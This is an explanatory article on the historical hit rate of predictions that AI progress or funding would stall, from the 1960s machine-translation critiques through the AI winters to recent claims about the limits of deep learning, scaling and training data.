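# How often predictions that AI would stall have been right

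## What a stall prediction is and what its base rate would measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) took its name from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Funding and enthusiasm for the field have risen and fallen since then, and from the 1960s onwards critics inside and outside it have predicted that progress would slow or stop, or that funders would lose patience and leave. Some of these predictions came true, and it should be possible to calculate how often by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number collected.

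People want this base rate because both sides of the argument about what AI will do next already appeal to the record. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recounts the field's earlier booms and busts and concludes that the cycle "is likely to continue". Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, reviews the forecasts of one much-cited sceptic, the newsletter writer Ed Zitron, finds nearly all of them wrong, and jokes about another fifty years of Zitron predicting the end of progress. Mitchell is reasoning from how often AI has slumped, and Luu from how often one person has wrongly announced a slump. Neither is measuring the share of all stall predictions that came true.

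The share of past stall predictions that came true is a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome in a whole class of cases. Suppose that share were one in five. Someone who knew nothing else about a new prediction could start from a probability of 20% and then adjust it based on the arguments. This works only if the new prediction resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and much of what people disagree about is whether it does.

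### Terms

A stall prediction is a dated public statement that AI progress, or support for it, will slow sharply, stop or reverse. "Dated" means only that the date of the statement is on record, so the statement need not contain a deadline. The title of Piekniewski (2018), *AI winter is well on its way*, is a stall prediction with no deadline. Criticism of present systems doesn't count. Mitchell complains that deep-learning systems (neural networks with many layers, which learn from data) make unpredictable errors on inputs unlike their training data. That is a description of a weakness in 2021, not a prediction about whether anyone would fix it.

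A field-wide prediction is about AI as a whole, while a method-bound one is about a single technique or subfield. For example, "Expert systems will disappoint" is a method-bound prediction about programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by following hand-written rules. It can come true while the rest of AI does well.

Someone who predicts a stall may mean either a capability stall or an AI winter. A capability stall is a period in which the abilities of AI systems improve little or not at all. If the best translation program of 2030 made as many errors as the best one of 2025, translation would have gone through a capability stall. An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced interest in AI research and funding for it, like the one that began in the late 1980s.

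An AI winter can happen without a stall in capabilities. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how speech recognition work progressed well at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, while the agency's other AI projects disappointed and its leaders cut back. Neural network researchers also kept working through the following years, under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, also in Communications of the ACM, summarizes Haigh's account of the period by saying that loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. So someone who predicted in 1985 that funding would fall was right, but there is a much weaker case for a prediction that AI would stop improving.

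An arrival forecast says when AI will reach some capability. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made a famous one in 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. (Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many such forecasts, points out that Simon still expected people to keep an economic advantage in some kinds of job.)

A forecast that a technology will arrive by a certain date can fail without AI having stalled. Mitchell lists several promises that self-driving cars would be on the roads by 2020, none of which came true, but also credits deep learning with the decade's major advances in speech recognition, machine translation and protein folding. Someone who promised driverless cars by 2020 and someone who predicted in 2015 that AI as a whole would stall by 2020 would both have been wrong.

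The last term is the resolution horizon, the time a scorer allows after a prediction before marking it right or wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own forecasts, allows one year and accepts that this punishes predictions that are merely early. Piekniewski's prediction, made in May 2018, came due in May 2020 on a two-year horizon but is still open on a ten-year one. Without a horizon, a stall prediction can never be marked wrong. Luu quotes a defence of Zitron, that he "isn't wrong, just early", which depends on there being no horizon.

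### Hit rate and recall

The hit rate is the share of scored stall predictions that came true:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

This formula excludes predictions that nobody can score, so the result depends heavily on which ones the scorer throws out. Luu left out Zitron's claim that progress towards artificial general intelligence will never happen, partly because no date could ever confirm it. Luu also left out a prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money. OpenAI did raise the money, so the prediction was correct. But a company that spends more than it earns has few other options, and counting enough predictions like this would push anyone's hit rate towards 100%.

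Half-right predictions cause trouble as well. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. If only full hits count, the rate is 33/69, or 48%. If a partial hit earns half a point, it is 39.5/69, or 57%. (These forecasts range over AI research, business and politics, so neither figure is a guide to how stall predictions do.)

Recall asks about the downturns instead of the predictions. It is the share of actual downturns that somebody predicted in advance:

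recall = downturns that somebody predicted / all downturns

An invented example shows how much recall and hit rate can differ. Over some decades, critics of a technology issue ten warnings of a downturn. Two downturns happen, each predicted by a different warning. Recall is 2/2, or 100%, because both downturns were predicted. The hit rate is 2/10, or 20%, because the other eight warnings were wrong. The table compares this case with two others, also invented.

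| Case | Warnings | Warnings that came true | Downturns | Downturns predicted | Hit rate | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten warnings, one correct for each downturn | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 100% |
| A single warning, which is correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Ten warnings, five of them correct about the same downturn | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 100% |

In the third case, the critics predicted the same two downturns as in the first, but five of them predicted one and a sixth predicted the other. Recall doesn't change, but the hit rate triples because a correct prediction is counted once for each person who makes it.

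Claims about sceptics' foresight are often claims about recall, the share of downturns that someone predicted. Someone who issues a warning every year will achieve perfect recall, even if most of the warnings are wrong. Mitchell observes that the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of a winter in 1984 and that one set in about five years later. This shows that at least one warning preceded that downturn, but not how many other warnings were wrong.

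Whether critics with a hit rate of 20% did badly depends on the chance rate, which is the hit rate that predictions made at random dates would reach.

### The downturns and the boom

Histories of AI commonly describe two downturns. The first came in the mid-1970s, after some earlier setbacks. In 1966 a committee sponsored by the US government reported unfavourably on machine translation, and American funding for it dried up. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved how little the simplest neural networks could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a hostile report on AI to Britain's Science Research Council, and the US Congress barred DARPA from funding work without a direct military use. Mitchell describes sharp funding cuts in both countries.

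In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the cuts fell on a few famous laboratories while the field around them grew. His best evidence is that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society of computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than money, so funding may still have fallen, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Muehlhauser found that the standard histories also disagree with one another. In one of them, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson dates the start of AI's "boomtimes" to about 1975, when other historians say the winter was just beginning.

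Few people dispute the second downturn, which followed a boom in the early 1980s. Companies rushed to buy expert systems, Japan launched its Fifth Generation computing project, and DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving military vehicles. The phrase "AI winter" comes from the height of this boom. McDermott used it, by analogy with nuclear winter, on a 1984 conference panel whose transcript was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

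DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and the expert-systems market failed at around the same time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the market's failure to specialised hardware that couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. Haigh gives more weight to maintenance. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, whose expert systems were the most celebrated, had 59 technical staff maintaining them, which few other firms could afford.

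It is less clear when this winter ended. Accounts usually date it from the late 1980s to the early 1990s, but Haigh calls it a two-decade slump and notes that by 2010 English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. He cautions that the slump may have been limited to the United States and Britain, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

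The present AI boom dates from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The boom was still continuing in 2026.

In six decades, AI has had two downturns, or one if Haigh is right about the 1970s. Recall over the whole period can therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, or just 0% or 100% on Haigh's count. A hit rate can take more values because there are many more predictions than downturns.

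### Which counts exist

Three web searches in early December 2026 found no published tally of stall predictions covering the whole period since the 1960s. The searches did not cover preprint servers or news archives, so one may exist there. People have instead published tallies of arrival forecasts and scorecards of individual sceptics.

Tallies of arrival forecasts go back at least to 2012, when Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that the experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a collection of 65 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He warned against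 drawing strong conclusions from the collection because it probably contained whatever forecasts were easiest to find. His study is also the nearest thing to a history of the sceptics' record, but he discusses whether the early critics argued well and does not score their predictions.

Forecasts of narrower achievements have done better. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that the surveyed experts had expected AI to pass 9 milestones by then, and that it had passed 10. In contrast, the yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. The review acknowledges a selection effect, since people who make notable near-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect a lot. Patrick Grady's archive, described in The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, cannot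 be used to calculate a hit rate because it includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open.

Scorecards of individual sceptics come closer to answering the question, but the two most recent reached opposite results. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts it linked to, dropped the untestable predictions, and found Zitron wrong on almost all the rest. Dave Goldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT to score 2,218 claims from the newsletter of Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of AI, against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* reports that, in this dataset, Marcus was right more often than not on the claims that could be checked.

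The two results are compatible because they cover different people and different kinds of claims. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms, but correctly saying that a system is broken is not predicting a stall. Zitron's list mixes forecasts about what AI can do with forecasts about company finances. To get a hit rate for stall predictions from either scorecard, someone would have to score those predictions separately. Neither scorecard covers the decades before 2022, so someone would also have to compile a list of predictions from that period.

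## Stall predictions from 1960 to 1992 and what followed

People still cite eight stall predictions from these years when they argue about the future of AI. These eight and nine from 2011 onwards make up the worked list, a set of 17 predictions that anyone can use to try out different scoring rules. The eight are on the list because they are famous, so they are a poor sample of what sceptics said at the time.

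### Translation and the limits of digital computers, 1960 to 1966

In the 1950s several American agencies paid for research on programs that would translate Russian science into English. Many researchers hoped the programs would translate as well as a human translator, with no human help. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem himself, thought this hope was delaying more modest but useful systems. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he called such translation "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable future".

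Bar-Hillel's example is a short story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure without thinking, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. The story doesn't mention these sizes, so a program won't find them by examining the surrounding words, however many it examines. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would get the word right, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

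His colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this would take a universal encyclopedia, and that even that wouldn't be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

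Bar-Hillel also had an explanation for why early progress had misled people. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles all but four of the words, and leaves three options for each of those, cuts this to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The job then looks almost finished, but the remaining words are the hard ones, and he expected them to take many times the effort already spent.

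Bar-Hillel's prediction applied to only one method, translation without human help. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey that includes his demonstration as an appendix, he expected commercial, partly mechanised translation in the near future. If "foreseeable" means ten or twenty years, his prediction was right. His stronger claim about imaginable programs was wrong, because the large language models of the 2020s can translate the sentence correctly. He was right that the problem needed knowledge from outside the text, but he thought no machine would ever have it. These models learn from enormous quantities of text, which gives them something close to the encyclopedia he dismissed.

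The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much broader prediction five years later. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, had hired him to assess its AI work (Brey, 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reported "signs of stagnation" in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Dreyfus saw early success on easy tasks followed by diminishing returns in every area except pattern recognition, which had never had any easy successes. For instance, the chess program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960, and Dreyfus found no improvement in it since.

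He blamed this on three things that people do and digital computers don't. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, because the whole board shapes what stands out (he called this fringe consciousness). People can also tell which features of a problem are essential. And they can leave a word or a goal vague until the situation requires them to be more exact, whereas a program needs every meaning fixed before it starts.

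Dreyfus therefore expected progress to continue where rules and meanings are explicit, as in draughts, simple logic and reading typed pages. He expected little progress in chess and none in everyday language until someone built "computers of an entirely different sort". He gave no date but wrote that "the boundary is near". Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus repeatedly treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none could exist. The same objection applies to Bar-Hillel's use of "imaginable".

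Dreyfus's forecast about chess soon proved wrong. An MIT program beat him in 1967, and by the mid-1980s the best programs played at master level, on digital computers and mostly by searching through moves. Programs could not handle everyday language for more than fifty years, until language models did so, also on digital computers. His forecast was about capability, and anyone who took it as a forecast about funding would have been wrong at first. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), ARPA (now DARPA) was turning AI from a few small projects into a large field, and it increased Stanford's allocation the year Dreyfus's paper came out.

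The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) wrote the report that ended most American funding for machine translation. ALPAC (1966) concluded that "there is no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and thought quick success "very unlikely". The committee used "machine translation" to mean useful text that no human had edited.

The committee relied on tests and prices. In one study, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people who read human translations. Editing the output helped but eliminated the savings. The Air Force's machine-aided system cost $36 per 1,000 words of Russian, while a government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. That service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in a typical month, so the committee didn't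 think the government had a translation shortage for machines to solve.

ALPAC did not predict permanent failure. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the MIT translation project and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, and it recommended continued support for computational linguistics as a science. The agencies cut translation research anyway. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that only a few American institutions still had projects. Hutchins (1996) concludes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years, although the decline had started earlier. Georgetown University's project had received no funding since 1963, while the University of Texas continued its work until 1975.

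On capability, ALPAC's prediction held for at least two decades, but only under its own definition of useful. The European Commission adopted a machine translation system in 1976 and had people edit the drafts. Hutchins agrees that the quality in 1966 was poor, and faults the committee for considering only American government readers of Russian when businesses elsewhere had wider needs. (Whether a report that causes a funding cut can also count as a correct prediction of one is a matter for the scoring rules.)

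### Perceptrons and the Lighthill report, 1969 to 1973

Dreyfus argued from what people seem to do when they think. Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague at MIT, joined him in trying for something stricter, a mathematical account of what one kind of machine can and cannot compute. The machine was the perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. A perceptron runs a set of small tests on an input, each with the result 0 or 1. It multiplies each result t by a weight w, adds everything up, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold θ:

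w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ > θ

Training means adjusting the weights. A simple example that shows the limits of this scheme is "exclusive or", where the machine should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. If each test looked at one input, the weights would have to meet four conditions.

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 and 0 | yes | w₁ > θ |
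| 0 and 1 | yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1 and 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. That contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no amount of training will help.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, applied the same kind of reasoning to pictures. They asked whether a perceptron could tell if a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, when each test covers only a small region. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces. No single test covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's total add up. If each change alone lifts the total over the threshold, both together must also do so, and the perceptron wrongly answers that the figure is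 connected.

These theorems remain true. The stall prediction is a separate remark about networks with more layers. An extra layer makes the exclusive or easy to compute. One unit detects "at least one input is 1", another detects "both are 1", and a final unit outputs yes when the first condition holds and the second does not. But nobody in 1969 had a good general method for training such networks. Minsky and Papert wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". In the fuller passage, reproduced by Quotewise, they call it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" this judgment, and allow that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in many-layered machines. They offered the prediction as a hunch, limited it to a particular method, and set no deadline.

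In *Quote Origin*, O'Toole (2026) calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It would not have looked like a misjudgment in 1979. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) recalls that for about a decade the rewards went to researchers who wrote explicit programs, many of whom took *Perceptrons* as proof that all neural networks were hopeless. He also admits that there was some hostility in the work, because he and Minsky thought people were wasting money and effort on perceptrons. But the book was not the only cause of the decline. Minsky and Papert had counted perhaps a hundred groups experimenting with perceptrons and similar machines, whose results were already "generally disappointing".

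The revival came in the mid-1980s with back-propagation, a method that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights accordingly. One small network learned the exclusive or after 2,232 training cycles. Papert found this slow and thought the new enthusiasm exaggerated, and Minsky later complained in an interview that his colleagues believed a "false rumor" that the old limits had gone away. Many-layered networks trained by back-propagation later led to the boom that began in 2012, so the hunch was wrong, though strong evidence against it took seventeen years to appear.

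James Lighthill's 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council covered all of AI, but mostly assessed past work. He complained that no part of the field had produced the impact its founders promised, which is not a prediction that it would stall. His forecast was about which research deserved support. He expected industrial automation and computer models of the brain to do well, and each to grow closer to its neighbouring discipline. He saw little future in the general-purpose work, much of it on robots, that was supposed to join them into one science of machine intelligence. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

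Lighthill's technical argument rested on the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, there are a million possible sequences six steps ahead and a trillion twelve steps ahead. Methods that solve toy problems by trying possibilities therefore break down on real ones. Haigh's account supports him on this. When researchers applied the new mathematics of computational complexity in the 1970s, they found that many problems in planning, learning and reasoning belonged to classes for which nobody knew a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

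British funding fell, as the council intended, and returned ten years later with the government's Alvey programme. Elsewhere the field kept growing, and nearly 1,000 people registered for its main international conference in 1977. Over the next two decades, vision, speech and robotics gradually became separate specialities, much as Lighthill expected. They came back together only after 2012, when neural networks began to do well at all of them.

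### The expert-systems boom and its aftermath, 1984 to 1992

The 1984 panel that popularised the phrase "AI winter" is the usual example of a correct prediction of a downturn. In the published transcript, Drew McDermott described a mood of unease among AI researchers and then imagined how things might stand five years later. The Strategic Computing Initiative has collapsed because its vehicles won't drive, Japan's Fifth Generation project has led nowhere, the start-ups have failed, large companies have lost interest, and researchers are renaming their projects to get funding. (Secondary accounts sometimes confuse him with another panellist, John McDermott, who built DEC's best-known expert system.)

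Much of this happened close to schedule. The military vehicle project ended in 1987, the market for expert systems failed, and researchers renamed their work. The Fifth Generation project lasted until 1992 but never had the commercial success its backers wanted. However, McDermott had introduced all this as a "worst case scenario" and said he didn't think it, or even a milder version of it, was very likely. He was urging his colleagues to be more careful about their promises. A scorer who counts the scenario as a field-wide prediction with a five-year limit has to mark it as a hit, while one who goes by what McDermott thought would happen has to mark it as a miss.

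Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, were far more confident in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, which based its case against expert systems on a theory of how people acquire skills. Beginners, they argued, follow rules. With experience people rely less on rules, until as experts they recognise a situation as similar to ones they have met before and see what to do. If an engineer asks such an expert for rules, the expert has to go back to the kind a beginner uses. The brothers predicted that a program built from these rules might become competent but would not consistently match the expert. They made an exception for tasks where people have no such intuition, such as working out which components a computer order needs.

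The prediction seems right about what became of expert systems, but the reason the brothers proposed is less well supported. The market for expert systems collapsed within a couple of years, but the usual explanations are hardware and maintenance, which could make a system fail however good its advice was. There was also some evidence against the ceiling the brothers proposed. In a blind comparison in 1979, specialists rated the treatment advice of MYCIN, a Stanford program for infectious diseases, at least as highly as that of Stanford's own medical faculty, though no hospital adopted the program for routine use.

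In 1992 Dreyfus reassessed the whole field in a new introduction to his best-known book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He wrote that the attempt to build general intelligence out of facts and rules "has reached a dead end". He argued that the programme had stopped solving its own problems and showed no sign of recovering, though he did not claim to have proved it impossible. Twenty years later this looked correct, because the most ambitious project of the kind, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense as millions of statements, had not led to general intelligence.

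In a second, less often quoted prediction from the same introduction, Dreyfus thought that neural networks, after years of neglect, were probably just getting their "deserved chance to fail". They could learn particular tasks, but he saw no reason why they would generalise to new cases as people do, since they lacked human bodies, needs and experience. Twenty years later, in 2012, the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The 1992 text therefore contains a good prediction about one method and a bad one about its rival, and its score depends on which one a scorer counts.

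The table sets out how capability and funding stood 5, 10 and 20 years after each prediction.

| Prediction | 5 years later | 10 years later | 20 years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No fully automatic, high-quality translation; US agencies still paying | Still none; most US funding gone | A Canadian system translates weather bulletins with little editing; nothing comparable for general text |
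| Dreyfus, 1965 | Programs play amateur chess; ARPA funding has grown | Chess still improving, language work confined to toy settings; money tighter at the leading US laboratories | Master-level chess, no general command of language; funding booming |
| ALPAC, 1966 | No useful unedited translation of general text; few US projects left | European Commission using edited machine drafts; US funding still low | Companies sell systems whose output needs editing; little US government money |
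| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Little progress on many-layered networks; little money | Much the same | Back-propagation works, and networks read handwritten digits; interest and funding recovering |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Early expert systems; British funding low | Expert systems on sale; British funding returning | No general machine intelligence; AI winter |
| McDermott, 1984 | Speech recognition improving; AI winter under way | Steady progress under other names; funding for "AI" still weak | No vehicle finishes DARPA's desert race for driverless cars; research on learning from data growing |
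| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986 | Expert systems have not displaced experts; their market has collapsed | Rules survive inside ordinary business software; little money for expert systems as such | Methods that learn from data dominate research |
| Dreyfus, 1992 | A chess computer beats the world champion, mainly by search; AI funding still weak | No general intelligence from rules; neural networks out of favour | Neural networks take off and investment follows; still no general intelligence from rules |

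### The quiet years

Well-known stall predictions are scarce between 1992 and about 2010, and the worked list has none. The closest are arguments that AI has permanent limits. For example, the physicist Roger Penrose argued in books published in 1989 and 1994 that no computer could reproduce human understanding, which could be true even if computers improved every year.

The likely reason is that sceptics usually write in response to large promises or large budgets, and for most of this period AI had neither. Researchers who were making progress often avoided calling their work AI, so many people thought the field had already ended, and critics had little reason to announce it.

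A 1995 prediction of a stall in AI capabilities would have been wrong within a few years. By the end of 1997, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, consumers could buy software that took dictation at normal speaking speed, and anyone with a web browser could get a rough translation for free. Almost nobody predicted a stall then, so the record has hardly any failed predictions from this period.

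## Stall predictions from 2011 to 2026 and what followed

Predictions that AI would stall returned when large promises about AI did. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast a "singularity" for 2045, by which time machines would have surpassed human intelligence and would be changing the world too fast for anyone to foresee how. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, 2011) that something like this might happen one day, but that it would be "a very long time coming".

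Allen and Greaves wrote that scientists would have to start learning about the human brain much faster to meet Kurzweil's date. AI Impacts breaks their argument into steps in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected brain science to get harder as it went deeper, an effect they called the complexity brake, because each advance uncovers more complexity.

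This barely counts as a stall prediction, because it mostly forecasts what will not arrive by its deadline, which is still nineteen years away. Its reasoning has held up less well, because developers built the AI of the 2020s by training large neural networks on a great deal of data, without a detailed theory of the brain.

### The limits of deep learning, 2018 to 2020

Six years after AlexNet, deep learning dominated AI and had become the sceptics' main target. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018), a psychologist at New York University, wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall". He did not expect deep learning to disappear, and wanted researchers to combine it with other techniques. He also warned that if driverless cars disappointed people as chatbots already had, the whole of AI could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. He gave no date for either the wall or the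 downturn.

His main argument was that neural networks do well on cases that lie between their training examples and badly on cases outside them. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example ended in 1, and when he gave the networks 15 (1111) they output 14 (1110). He saw the same weakness in a 2017 test of question-answering programs by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages the programs had to read. Average accuracy across sixteen programs fell from 75% to 36%.

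Marcus also listed everyday questions that he thought deep learning could do little with, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models, which are deep-learning systems, now answer these easily. A defender could reply that many of these models also search the web and run ordinary code, which is arguably the kind of supplement he was asking for. The conditional warning is easier to check, since the driverless cars promised for 2020 did not arrive on time and no downturn followed.

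Piekniewski was more certain. He compared an AI winter to a stock-market crash, which is almost certain to happen but can't be precisely timed. He saw signs of "a huge decline in deep learning", and probably in AI as a whole, and thought it might come "sooner rather than later". Some of his evidence was slight. For example, he counted tweets by Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, and found they had fallen from 0.8 a day in 2016 to under 0.3 in 2018.

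Piekniewski's better evidence was about self-driving cars and scale. An Uber test car had just killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Nvidia's test car could not drive ten miles without a person taking over. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Piekniewski asked whether a version a thousand times bigger would be qualitatively better, and answered "Apparently not", because image classifiers had stopped gaining much from extra computation. He thought more computation would help only if there were far more data, which in practice existed only in simulated games.

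OpenAI's GPT-3 was a rough test of this two years later. It was a language model with 175 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as AlexNet, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in a way that smaller models could not. Piekniewski was right that enlarging AlexNet itself would not have achieved this, since GPT-3 had a different design and worked on text. But he was wrong about the data, because a language model learns by predicting the next word and can therefore use ordinary web pages that nobody has labelled.

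The most quantitative of these predictions came from a group led from MIT. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, went through 1,058 research papers to see how much computation each improvement had cost. In image recognition, they found that the computation needed grew with about the ninth power of performance:

computation ∝ (1 / error rate)⁹

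Halving the error rate would therefore take 2⁹, or 512, times as much computation. Statistical theory suggests that, at best, error falls with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. The network has to grow in step with the data, so it must also be four times larger. The computation needed for training depends on the product of the two, so it rises 4 × 4 = 16 times. Because 16 is so far below 512, the authors thought large savings were possible.

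They then estimated that cutting the error rate on ImageNet from 11.5% to 5% would cost about $100 billion on the more optimistic of their two projections, and they did not expect anyone to pay. They predicted that "along current trends" deep learning would not reach targets like this, and that performance would stagnate unless researchers found much more efficient methods. They expected the stagnation "soon" but gave no year.

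The ImageNet error rate kept falling, to about 9% with a Google model called CoCa in 2022, but that is still well above 5%. By then most of the effort and money in AI was moving to language models. Companies spent far more on computation than they had in 2020, and methods also became more efficient. The prediction assumed that the trends of the time would continue, and they didn't, so it is hard to say whether it failed or was never tested.

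### The limits of scaling, 2022 to 2024

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models got predictably better at predicting words as developers increased model size, training data and computation. These patterns, which became known as scaling laws, encouraged developers to build much larger models. Most later stall predictions are about whether scaling up would keep improving the models.

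In an essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus doubted that scaling would keep working. The text was less blunt than the title, saying that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He argued that predicting words was not the same as understanding them, and that the scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding as Moore's law arguably had for computer chips. He cited research on models even larger than GPT-3, in which size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with programs that manipulate explicit symbols. A purely symbolic program had recently beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one in a contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map each time.

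OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and Marcus has since called it vastly better than GPT-3. If Marcus meant that larger models were about to stop improving, he was wrong. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as explaining why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area. That description fits much of the essay, but the essay also used the word "already", which made it a claim about 2022 as well.

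*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, by 2026, and other text between 2030 and 2040. Training sets were growing much faster than the supply of human-written text. Data would then become the main limit on scaling, and "we might see a slowdown in AI progress". The paper warned that these trends might not continue, particularly if researchers found ways for models to learn more from less data.

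The 2024 revision of "Will we run out of data?" concluded that developers would use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The supply was larger than first estimated because carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as hand-picked sources, and developers could get some benefit from using the same text several times.

The indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Filtering removes most of them, but training on the rest more than once brings the total back up to the equivalent of about 400 trillion. The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, which gives the revised date.

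The authors abandoned the 2026 date, and the slowdown had not come by late 2026. It is too early to judge their revised forecast. It is also narrower than people tend to suggest when they cite it, because running out of public human text stops progress only if nothing else can replace it. The revision discusses several possible replacements, including AI-generated text.

Bill Gates made the next prediction in October 2023, in an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt. According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he saw many reasons to believe that GPT technology had reached a plateau, but said that many good people at OpenAI disagreed and that he could be wrong. Sumability's *Gates*, a summary of his remarks, adds that he expected accuracy to rise considerably within two to five years while costs fell. He was therefore not predicting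 that AI would stop improving, and his claim about GPT-5 could be checked once OpenAI released it.

GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Woznicki's *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a revolution* describes a hostile reception from users and suggests that Gates foresaw it. But many of those users were comparing GPT-5 with models that were only months old. Gates was comparing it with GPT-4, which was more than two years old by then, and the improvement over GPT-4 was large, at least in mathematics and programming.

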